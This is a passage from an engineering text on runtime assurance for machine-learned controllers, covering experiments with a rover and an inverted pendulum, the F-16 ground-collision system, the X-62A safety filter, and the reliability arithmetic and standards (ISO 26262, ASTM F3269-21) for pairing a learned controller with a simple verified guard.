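The round trip has to finish within the 4-millisecond control period. The slowest one finished with 24 microseconds left, or 0.6% of the period. It took almost 14 times as long as the fastest, which took 289 microseconds.

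The figure of 3,976 microseconds is not a worst-case bound either. At 250 cycles a second, 10,000 measurements cover 40 seconds of operation. If the cycles are independent, a test with no late results is still compatible with a rate of about 3 late results in 10,000, or one every 13 seconds.

A late result does not make the pole fall, because the safe controller takes over. Safety depends on the timing of the safe domain's own steps, which take about 13 microseconds in total. Even if memory interference slowed them by a factor of 88, the worst slowdown measured on any of the boards discussed earlier, they would take 1.1 milliseconds and still fit within the monitor's period. The narrow margin therefore mostly threatens to reduce how much of the time the network is in control. A formal safety argument would still need an upper bound on the time the safe domain's steps take.

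### The Sant'Anna rover

Nesti and colleagues had no equations covering everything the rover might meet in a corridor, so they replaced the ellipsoid with a safety envelope of three zones around the rover. The safe controller caps the speed at 1.5 metres per second when an obstacle is in the outer zone and at 1 metre per second when one is in the middle zone. If an obstacle is in the inner zone, the controller stops the rover until a person acknowledges the stop. Nesti and colleagues set these values by experiment because the wheels slip on the corridor floor.

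They then ran four tests:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Driving at a wall at close to top speed, about 3 m/s | The zones slowed the rover in steps and prevented a collision |
| Normal trip through the corridor | The rover reached the end without a safety stop |
| Cardboard box thrown in front of the rover | The monitor triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond cycle |
| Simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands | The zones limited the speed, mainly in the bends, and the rover reached the end without a safety stop |

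The 100 milliseconds in the third test is the time until the stop command, after which the rover still has to brake. At 1 metre per second, and braking at the 3 metres per second squared assumed in earlier examples, it would travel up to 27 centimetres after the box appeared.

The speed limits had no effect in the normal trip because the network's output cannot exceed 1 metre per second, which is also the limit in the middle zone. The only evidence about the limits therefore comes from the wall test and the attack.

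In the mild attack that was tested, an outside user sent a number over the network, and the software multiplied the speed commands by it. Nesti and colleagues concede that this may not count as a proper cyber-attack. Nobody tried to break out of the Linux partition, as the red team did with the HACMS helicopter, or to overload the shared memory. The small side zones are adequate only because the driving network normally keeps to 1 metre per second or less, but that limit belongs to the untrusted network, and the attack removed it. The rover did not hit a wall at 2 metres per second, but it might have if the attacker had also controlled the steering, as a real intruder could. Capping the speed at 1 metre per second everywhere in the safe domain would close this gap.

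The networks were also tiny, with 769 parameters for the pendulum and about 10,700 for the rover. Even the larger one would need only about 43 kilobytes in 32-bit numbers. Both ran on ordinary processor cores. The experiments therefore did not include a graphics processor or the heavy memory traffic of a large network, which caused most of the timing trouble on other boards. CLARE can partition the cache and reserve memory bandwidth, but networks this small barely test either function.

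Running Linux and ROS 2 in the rover's safe domain had drawbacks beyond the extra unverified code. The domain needed two processor cores, compared with one on the pendulum, and Nesti and colleagues report that ROS 2 sometimes behaved unexpectedly. Its execution time stayed below 100 milliseconds in 3,000 measurements, or about five minutes of driving. Assigning the ports and cores to the two partitions took several attempts.

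The study is good evidence that the whole arrangement can fit and work on one small chip. It is much weaker evidence about how often the arrangement would fail, because the published results for each test come from a single run.

### How an F-16 decides to pull up

The US Air Force has had a similar system in service since 2014, with a human pilot in place of the learned controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which Lockheed Martin developed with the Air Force and NASA, takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Pilots of fast jets can faint or become disoriented in hard turns and then crash an undamaged aircraft. Such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*.

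The system uses the aircraft's position, its performance and a stored terrain map to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Its safe controller performs a single manoeuvre, rolling the wings level and pulling up at 5 g. The recoverable set consists of the states from which this manoeuvre would clear the terrain.

A simplified calculation shows where the boundary lies. Over flat ground, an aircraft at speed $v$ in a dive of angle $\gamma$ needs a height of about

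$$h = v\,t\sin\gamma + \frac{v^2}{(n-1)\,g}\,(1-\cos\gamma)$$

where $t$ is the time it takes to roll level, $n$ the pull in g and $g$ the acceleration of gravity. The first term is the height lost while rolling and the second the height lost while pulling up. At 250 metres per second in a 30-degree dive, with one second to roll and a 5 g pull, the aircraft needs about 340 metres. It would otherwise hit the ground 2.7 seconds later.

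Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, so a recovery that starts too early is a nuisance and could ruin an attack run. To avoid this, the system is meant to wait until the last instant at which the manoeuvre can still prevent the crash. Lockheed Martin gives no figure in seconds. In the example, each second earlier that the recovery started would mean starting it 125 metres higher. The pilot can also override the system.

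According to Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery*, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure over 103 test flights, in a series that ended in 2010. This is a strong result, but even if the tests were typical of real use, the true failure rate could still be about 1 in 560 recoveries.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, and the head of its Israeli branch gave the same figures as minimums in JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. The higher count may simply include a later save. One of the rescued pilots was a student who lost consciousness and woke up during the automatic recovery.

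Counting saves requires judgement, because nobody knows for certain what the pilot would have done. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three incidents with the F-22, which has a different version of the system. The Air Force Safety Center counts all three as saves, while Lockheed Martin is sure of only one.

The counts also don't show how often the system took control unnecessarily. Twelve saves since 2014 is about one a year across a fleet of more than 600 F-16s. If each aircraft flew 200 hours a year, that would be one save in roughly 120,000 flight hours. A system that intervened needlessly once in 10,000 hours would produce 12 false recoveries for every real one, which explains why the developers made it wait so long before taking control.

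This is probably the best operational record of any system that takes control automatically from an untrusted controller. But the problem is easier than a car's because the ground does not move and is already on the map. The monitor does not have to recognise anything, whereas a car's monitor has to recognise pedestrians, who are not on any map. AFRL notes that the system relies on GPS, which makes it vulnerable to the false signals discussed earlier.

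### Runtime assurance on the X-62A

The X-62A, also called VISTA, is a modified F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School uses for experiments with autonomous flight. In September 2024, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues tested a safety filter on it in 14 scenarios over five flights (*Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, 2026). A human pilot flew the aircraft and tried to break the filter's limits.

Their system, Guardrails, has a backup manoeuvre, a 180-degree turn at constant height. It repeatedly simulates this turn from the aircraft's present state and finds $h$, the smallest safety margin along the way. It then mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

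$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\,h)}$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant. If $\beta$ is 1, the backup's share is 5% at a margin of 3, 37% at a margin of 1, and 100% when the margin reaches zero.

The safety proof holds despite the usual danger of blending, because a bad mixture can only move the aircraft towards the edge of the safe set, where the pilot's share falls to zero. The proof assumes that the equations of motion are correct, but Singletary and colleagues used simplified ones that leave out wind and changes in airspeed.

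The results were good but less tidy than the proof:

- With limits of 0.2 and 4 g, the pilot pulled much harder than allowed. Guardrails never commanded more than 4 g, but the measured load exceeded the limits by fractions of a g, because the aircraft responds in a more complicated way than the model.
- With a floor at 18,700 feet and a ceiling at 22,700, the aircraft stayed between them. It bobbed up and down while the pilot pushed against a limit, and Guardrails began to intervene well before the aircraft reached the floor.
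- Near a geofence, Guardrails turned the aircraft until it flew parallel to the boundary, and held it there while the pilot tried to roll towards the forbidden side.

Giving the backup more control near the limits would reduce the bobbing, but Singletary and colleagues decided that preserving the pilot's control mattered more.

When Singletary and colleagues enforced several limits at once, the aircraft banked to 75 degrees beside the geofence. A level turn at that angle requires 3.86 g, just under the 4 g limit. At 76 degrees it requires 4.13 g, so an aircraft that needed a slightly tighter turn would have had to lose height or exceed the load limit. The aircraft also lost speed rapidly in some tests, which no constraint covered. The researchers propose adding limits on pitch and on the angle at which the wings meet the air.

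They count all 14 scenarios as successes, which seems fair if small overshoots of the load limit are acceptable. Singletary also runs a company that develops this kind of safety software, so independent replication of the tests would be valuable.

Neural networks also flew the X-62A in DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which tested learned agents in dogfights but relied on a human pilot as the safeguard. DARPA (2023) reported that a safety pilot was on board to take over, and that the flights had no major issues but differed somewhat from the simulations. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. In the later dogfights against a crewed F-16, the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. At that speed an aircraft covers 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds, leaving a safety pilot very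 little time to notice a mistake and react. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the outcomes of the first dogfights are classified.

*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested the combination that matters most here, a neural network under an automatic safety filter, but only in simulation. The network, trained by reinforcement learning, flew a model of the X-62A fitted to flight-test data.

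| Test | Who or what flew | Protection | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA's flights | Learned agents | Safety pilots | Real aircraft |
| Singletary and colleagues | A human pilot trying to break the limits | Automatic filter | Real aircraft |
| *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing* | Neural network | Automatic filter | Simulation |

A pilot who tries to break the limits is a reasonable substitute for a faulty network, because the filter treats all commands the same way. However, a network can issue a different extreme command in every cycle, faster than a pilot can move a stick, and such rapid changes might make the bobbing worse.

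### Collins Aerospace's learned taxiing

Collins Aerospace applied runtime assurance to an aircraft that steers itself on the ground. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a neural network that estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is from the centre line of the runway or taxiway. The aircraft must not leave the pavement, but it should not stop on a runway without good reason.

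Three conventional monitors estimate the same distance in different ways. One adds up GPS velocities, one uses ordinary edge detection to look for the centre line in camera images, and one adds up accelerations from an inertial sensor. A selector always uses the monitor with the smallest expected error.

The system needs this selector because two of its position estimates drift. If the GPS velocity is wrong by 0.05 metres per second, the estimated position is off by 3 metres after a minute. An acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared grows faster, because the system integrates acceleration twice to get position, and puts the estimate off by 18 metres in the same time. The vision monitor does not drift this way, so the system uses it to reset the GPS estimate. It uses the inertial monitor only when the other two are unavailable.

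The system can issue three commands: normal, slow and halt. It orders a halt if the aircraft is too far from the centre line, and a slowdown or a halt if it predicts that the aircraft would be too far away by the time it stopped. At low speed the aircraft needs less room to stop, and the network has more time to correct its estimate. A fourth monitor checks whether the current images resemble the training data, and the system uses this to decide when to return to normal speed. Slowing down thus avoids many of the stops that a plain switch to a safe controller would cause.

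Cofer's team trained networks badly to provoke errors. They trained one only on morning images and had it steer at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and had it steer at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe.

Changing the light is a more realistic fault than doubling a rover's speed. But Cofer gives no success rates and does not say whether the runs used a real aircraft or a simulator. The vision monitor might also share the network's weaknesses, since low sun can hide a painted line from edge detection too. Cofer asks whether monitors and backups can always be simpler to verify than the network. They probably can be on a runway, because the aircraft has a marked line to follow and a database of where the pavement is.

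### NVIDIA's two driving stacks

A commercial version of the idea is already on sale in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. Its NVIDIA software has two "stacks", or complete sets of driving software. A learned stack, which goes from sensor data to driving decisions, does most of the driving, while a classical stack runs in parallel and provides what NVIDIA calls guardrails. NVIDIA says the classical stack adds redundancy in sensing, planning and execution, so it should do more than a final check on the brakes.

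Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, listed the parts of the company's full driving stack: a family of learned driving models called Alpamayo, a "policy and safety evaluator", classical driving tools and a safety operating system called Halos. The evaluator presumably acts as a runtime monitor, but the list does not cover what happens when the learned models and the classical tools disagree. The version of Alpamayo that NVIDIA released to researchers has 10 billion parameters, almost a million times as many as the rover's network.

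NVIDIA publishes no intervention rate alongside these claims, but cites the CLA's top rating from Euro NCAP, a European programme that tests the safety of new cars. The rating takes account of features such as emergency braking, so it is evidence that the finished car protects people well in standard tests. It does not measure how often the classical stack overrules the learned one in ordinary traffic, or how often those interventions are correct. The results for Synergistic Simplex did include counts of collisions and completed routes, although only from simulation.

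Even a published rate would need careful definition. Suppose the classical stack checks ten plans a second and overrules the learned stack for 2 seconds once every 10 hours of driving. It rejects 20 plans out of 360,000. The manufacturer could accurately report that the car accepts 99.99% of the learned stack's plans, while an owner who drives an hour a day would have the classical stack intervene once every ten days.

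A low rate could mean that the learned stack rarely makes mistakes or that the classical stack rarely detects them. To find out which, engineers would have to replay a sample of drives and look for dangerous plans that the classical stack accepted and safe ones that it rejected. If a driver supervises the car, engineers would also have to include the times the driver braked before either stack reacted, because a count of automatic interventions would omit them.

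## How can anyone show that the combination is safe enough?

Replaying recorded drives can reveal dangerous plans that a monitor accepted, but it can't show that such plans are rare enough. For aircraft, the usual target is that each failure that could cause a crash occurs less than once in a billion flight hours. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) explains where this number comes from. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, flies about 10 million hours in total. If each aircraft has ten critical systems, and each system can fail catastrophically in ten ways, there are 100 ways to lose an aircraft. If each of these failures occurred once in a billion hours, together they would cause about one crash in the life of the fleet.

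### Three billion hours without a failure

Suppose failures occur at a constant rate $\lambda$. The chance of seeing none in $t$ hours of testing is $e^{-\lambda t}$. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below $\lambda$, engineers need a test so long that a system with that rate would have had only a 5% chance of passing:

$$e^{-\lambda t} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

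Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours takes about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. A fleet of 4,000 robotaxis driving 10 hours a day would need about 205 years. One failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) uses the milder standard of even odds, which still requires about a billion hours. A retrained network is a different system, so strictly speaking the count starts again with every update.

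Simulated test hours cost less than real ones, but they count as evidence only if the simulator accurately models the rare events that matter. The simulator that Jäger and colleagues used, for example, gave slightly overoptimistic results for their real robot.

Testing works for modest claims. Supporting a claim that the failure probability is no more than 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, and Littlewood and Rushby consider this roughly the practical limit. The trials must present situations in the same proportions as real use, and someone must be able to tell whether each response was correct. A reactor's protection system comes much closer to meeting these conditions than a car in city traffic.

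### A reliable channel and a possibly perfect one

Testing two channels separately and multiplying their failure rates usually underestimates how often both fail together, because some situations are harder than others and both channels tend to fail in the hard ones. Suppose 1% of scenes are hard, and each of two pedestrian detectors misses 10% of the pedestrians in those scenes and none elsewhere. Each detector then misses 1 in 1,000 pedestrians overall, so multiplication predicts that both will miss the same pedestrian once in 1,000,000 times. Even if their misses are independent within the hard scenes, both miss the same pedestrian once in 10,000 times, a hundred times as often as predicted.

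Littlewood and Rushby found a way around this for pairs in which one channel is very simple. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system had about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. It was allowed to fail on up to 1 in 1,000 demands, which are occasions when the system has to act. The secondary system was hard-wired and simple enough that it might have no design faults.

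Let $p$ be the probability that the complex channel fails on a randomly chosen demand, and $q$ the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. "Perfect" here means that the channel will never have a critical failure, however long it runs. The pair can fail only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect, because in every other case at least one of them works. An imperfect simple channel might still work on that demand, but Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that it fails whenever the complex one does. This gives

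$$P(\text{pair fails}) \le P(\text{complex fails and simple is imperfect}) = p\,q$$

The last step assumes that, once $p$ and $q$ are known, learning that the simple channel is imperfect does not change the probability that the complex channel fails on this demand. This independence assumption is much weaker than assuming that the two channels fail independently, because imperfection is a fixed property of a program and does not become more likely when a demand is hard.

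With $p$ at 1 in 10,000 and $q$ at 1 in 1,000, the pair fails on at most 1 demand in 10 million. Showing this by testing the pair would take 30 million demands. Testing the complex channel separately takes only 30,000, and the simple channel needs proofs and analysis.

The result is an average over systems that might have been built, which matters for a fleet running identical software. The simple channel has a 0.1% chance of containing a flaw, in which case every vehicle has it and the pair may fail as often as 1 demand in 10,000. In the other 99.9% of cases, the channel is perfect and the pair never fails for this reason. The bound also gives little assurance against attacks, because an intruder who controls the complex channel can make it fail at will, so $p$ is 1 and only $q$ remains.

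Assessors have to judge $q$ from the proofs, the tests and the simplicity of the design, because nobody can measure it by counting. Littlewood and Rushby report that values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 seem credible, but admit that there is no experience in assessing such probabilities. A single failure in the final tests would prove that the channel is imperfect, and it would have to be replaced.

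Uncertainty about $p$ and $q$ can also reintroduce dependence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the engineers misunderstood what the system has to do. If they did, $p$ is 1 in 1,000 and $q$ is 1 in 100; otherwise both are negligible. The averages are still 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, but the bound on the pair's failure probability is 1 in a million, ten times the product of the averages.

Littlewood and Rushby handle this by adding a term $C$ for causes that defeat both channels:

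$$P(\text{pair fails}) \le C + p\,q$$

They suggest 1 in 100,000 for $C$, which matches a limit that British nuclear assessors place on claims about common causes. In the example, $C$ then accounts for 99% of the total, so further proofs about the simple channel would barely reduce it. Littlewood and Povyakalo instead "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% sure that $p$ is below 1 in 10,000 and 90% sure of the same for $q$ can be at least 85% sure that the pair fails less than once in 100 million demands. This avoids $C$, but it leaves a 15% doubt that a certification authority may not accept.

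### Counting needless interventions

A Simplex system differs from Sizewell B because its learned controller runs all the time instead of waiting for a demand. Littlewood and Rushby extend their result to such monitored systems by replacing $p$ with $F$, the rate at which the main channel does something dangerous. They also count needless interventions:

$$\text{Risk} \le c_1\,(M_1 + F q_1) + c_2\,(M_2 + G q_2)$$

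Here $c_1$ is the loss from a missed danger and $c_2$ the loss from a needless intervention. The probabilities that the monitor is imperfect in these two respects are $q_1$ and $q_2$, and $G$ is the rate of needless interventions if it is imperfect in the second respect. $M_1$ and $M_2$ account for failures of anything the two channels share.

Suppose the learned controller does something dangerous once in 10,000 hours, and both $q_1$ and $q_2$ are 1 in 1,000. Leaving out shared parts, the system misses a danger at most once in 10 million hours. If an imperfect monitor would intervene needlessly once in 100 hours, the expected rate of needless interventions is one in 100,000 hours, a hundred times the bound on missed dangers. The two risks are equal if a needless stop does a hundredth of the harm of a missed danger. That could be true on a motorway, but a needless stop in the corridor does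 almost no harm.

For a machine, $q_1$ has to cover the monitor, the switch, the safe controller and the hypervisor, because all four must be free of critical faults. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing such a fault, $q_1$ is up to 4 in 1,000.

Most of the perception monitors described earlier do not improve the formula's bound. A detector known to miss some of a network's mistakes is certainly imperfect, so $q_1$ is 1 and the bound is no better than it would be for the learned controller alone. Such a detector may still prevent many accidents. But to quantify that benefit, engineers would have to know how often it fails on the same scenes where the network fails, which is the problem the formula was meant to avoid.

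### When the channels share a sensor or a requirement

The corridor rover's network and monitor use the same lidar. If the lidar wrongly reports a clear path once in 100,000 hours, $M_1$ is a hundred times larger than the 1 in 10 million calculated above, and the quality of the monitor's software hardly matters. The processing of sensor data can also be a shared weakness. Littlewood and Rushby mention a 2008 Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, caused by a poor algorithm for removing spikes from readings of the angle at which air meets the wings.

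Shared assumptions are harder to find than shared parts. On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and whichever was judged healthier was supposed to send the commands. That computer had a fault that prevented it from sending anything. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored its warnings unless both control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably did this to avoid false alarms. The same mistaken assumption, that the computer judged healthier was working, had therefore disabled both the pumps and the warning.

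They conclude that a monitor should check properties taken from the safety argument for the whole aircraft, such as whether fuel is distributed sensibly among the tanks. Checking that each component follows its own specification is much less useful, because the mistake is often in the specification.

A monitor can also make things worse while meeting its specification. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as impossible, and therefore as a sign that a data bus had failed. The aircraft was stalling and had in fact exceeded that rate. The automatic reset blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. This monitor could still have been perfect by Littlewood and Rushby's definition, which concerns only the property a monitor checks. How well that property matches the real danger varies from case to case, so engineers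 have to measure it as a failure rate. The lidar proof in *Perception Simplex* has the same limitation, since it does not establish how often fog will violate its conditions.

### Splitting a requirement between channels in a car

The car industry uses categories instead of multiplying probabilities. ISO 26262 ranks safety requirements from ASIL A to ASIL D, with QM (ordinary quality management) below them. In a step called decomposition, engineers may split an ASIL D requirement between two redundant channels, developed to D and QM, C and A, or B and B. The combined system must still pass integration tests at level D, and the targets for random hardware failures stay the same.

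The obvious split for a learned controller is to assign QM to the network and ASIL D to the safe side. Similarly, aviation guidelines suggest that a Level C main channel with a Level A monitor can form a Level A system, as in Sha's autopilot example.

Each channel must meet the original requirement by itself, which limits this split. Suppose the requirement is "brake for anything in the lane", and the safe side is a lidar check that covers only stationary obstacles. Engineers can then decompose only the requirement to brake for stationary obstacles. Braking for a pedestrian who walks into the lane remains an ASIL D requirement on the learned software alone.

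Engineers must also show that the channels are sufficiently independent, which they do with a dependent-failure analysis. They look for ways a failure in one channel could cause a failure in the other. For example, the network's memory traffic could delay the braking code, or a short circuit in the network's computer could drain a shared battery. They also look for single causes that could make both channels fail, such as a blocked sensor, a wrong calibration file or a bug in a compiler that both teams use. They must remove each dependency or show that a countermeasure controls it.

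The requirement also belongs on this list. If both teams receive a specification that mentions cars, cyclists and pedestrians, both may overlook a lorry lying on its side, even if they share no hardware or code. Decomposition therefore depends on much the same judgement as Littlewood and Rushby's $C$, but the letters make this harder to see, because "B plus B" looks like arithmetic even though it doesn't give the rate at which the two channels will fail together.

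### What ASTM F3269-21 requires

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), numbered F3269-21, turns the Simplex architecture into requirements for aircraft, mainly unmanned ones. ASTM lists this edition as active. "Assured" is its word for a component with enough evidence behind it. The learned controller is the "complex function", which may be unassured, while these four components must be assured:

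| Component | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Input manager | Check all incoming data for validity and consistency, and report its accuracy and delay |
| Safety monitor | Evaluate behaviour continuously, detect when the aircraft will leave its safe state, and select exactly one source of commands |
| Switch | Obey only the monitor, and pass on exactly one source at all times |
| Recovery function (the safe controller) | Use only assured data, be ready when selected, and keep the aircraft within its limits |

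The designer must also quantify every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, prevent harmful jolts when control changes, and handle failures of the four components themselves.

The most useful requirement concerns coverage. Let $D_{M_j}$ be the operating conditions in which monitor $j$ provably detects misbehaviour, and $D_{R_i}$ those in which recovery function $i$ provably keeps the aircraft safe. The system covers

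$$D = \Big(\bigcup_i D_{R_i}\Big) \cap \Big(\bigcup_j D_{M_j}\Big)$$

and the aircraft may use it only there. Suppose a drone's monitor needs GPS, which fails under bridges, and its only recovery is to land, which does not work over water. The drone must then avoid both, unless its designers add another monitor or another recovery. The formula is a minimum, because a monitor and a recovery function can both work at some point without suiting each other. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, a paper by members of the group that revised the standard, add that the monitor must be able to trigger a suitable recovery.

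The standard sets no failure rate. A separate safety assessment determines the required level of assurance, based on what would happen if the complex function failed. Nagarajan and colleagues state more plainly than the standard does that if the complex function would have needed Level A, the components that bound it need Level A too. The standard does not cover the integration of hardware and software, so applicants need guidance such as AMC 20-193 to determine whether the monitor may share a chip with the network.

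The standard is less strict about false alarms than about missed dangers. It recommends but does not require that designers choose a threshold with an acceptable false-alarm rate and prevent frequent switching. After Flight 903, this looks too lenient for any aircraft on which a needless recovery could be dangerous.

A learned perception system causes the most trouble at the input manager, which is supposed to turn unassured data into data the monitor can trust. ASTM gives the example of checking that a compass reading lies between 0 and 360 degrees. A similar check on a list of detected pedestrians can reject an impossible position, but it cannot reveal that someone is missing from the list.

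### Standards for the learned part itself

Other standards bodies have been working on evidence about the learned component. In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles. It builds on ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers systems that work as designed but not well enough, such as a network that fails to detect a pedestrian in an unusual costume. The document requires developers to derive safety requirements for the AI system, manage the datasets as carefully as the software, write an argument that the result is safe, and keep checking it after release. A PAS is a preliminary document that ISO must eventually convert into another type or withdraw.

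ISO/IEC TS 22440, still a draft in 2025, is meant to cover AI in safety functions across industries. It follows a 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which classifies AI technologies by how far existing safety methods can apply to them. The report also describes conventional components that supervise an AI component, so its approach does not rely only on evidence about that component.

In aviation, SAE ARP6983 was also a draft in 2025. SAE is writing it with EUROCAE, its European counterpart, for models that are trained in advance and do not change in flight. Under the draft, developers trace requirements through the training data and the model to the hardware that runs it. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA calls this kind of evidence "learning assurance" and also asks for a precise description of the conditions the model is meant to handle. In November 2025, EASA published a formal proposal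 on AI trustworthiness for consultation. Neither the draft standard nor the proposal binds applicants, but both indicate what authorities are likely to ask for.

None of these documents provides an accepted way to derive a failure rate from good data management. A developer can show that the training images include enough rain, darkness and wheelchairs, which makes mistakes less likely, but nobody can calculate a rate such as 1 in 10 million from that evidence.

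### Guarding or assuring the learned part

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, doubt that this effort has the right target. Classical assurance depends on knowing how a critical component works, which they consider infeasible for neural networks. They would therefore minimise trust in the learned part and guard it with a series of simpler systems, some of them conventional and highly assured. They contrast this "safe use of AI" with "safe AI", and believe that attempts at safe AI typically provide little credible assurance.

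The case for relying on a guard is strongest where simple instruments can measure the danger and a safe response exists. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a cargo drone from the German Aerospace Center that must not fly over populated areas. If it crosses the boundary, the guard ends the flight. The guard needs only a position and a map, whatever kind of controller is flying the drone. The F-16's ground-collision system has the same advantage. Engineers can also retrain a neural-network controller without repeating the safety argument for the guard, which ASTM lists as a benefit of the approach.

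The opposing view is that no simple guard is adequate for perception, so engineers have to assure the learned part. A guard that calculates braking distance perfectly is still useless if it gets its list of obstacles from the network and the network has missed a pedestrian. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) criticises traditional monitors for taking such information for granted. Even *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), which offers a standard safety argument for a monitor around a learned component, acknowledges limits when the monitor guards a sensor. Bansal and colleagues call the limited performance of verifiable monitors a major bottleneck. Their own lidar check avoids the network but brakes needlessly. To brake less often, a guard needs information about lanes and where people are going, most of which comes from machine learning.

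The two sides partly agree. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a guard for perception may itself need machine learning, and that both approaches then have a place. They want such a guard to differ from the main network and to be demonstrably more reliable. But a learned guard cannot plausibly be perfect, so the $p \times q$ argument no longer applies. The guard and the main network could find the same scenes hard, as the two pedestrian detectors did. Engineers would therefore have to test the two together, and testing can support only modest claims.

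The remaining risk depends heavily on how much the guard covers, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the learned controller makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 hours, and a simple guard covers 90% of those mistakes, with a 1 in 1,000 chance that the guard is imperfect. The uncovered mistakes alone occur once in 100,000 hours, and the covered ones add less than 1% to that rate. Stronger proof that cut the guard's chance of being imperfect tenfold would therefore barely change the total. Making the controller's mistakes ten times rarer, or raising the guard's coverage from 90% to 99%, would reduce the total about tenfold.

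ASTM's coverage rule resolves this by keeping the aircraft out of conditions that the guard does not cover. A drone can stay away from bridges, but a city car can't avoid streets where pedestrians might step into the road. It can drive more slowly there, so that a simple braking guard prevents more of the collisions and safety depends less on the network.
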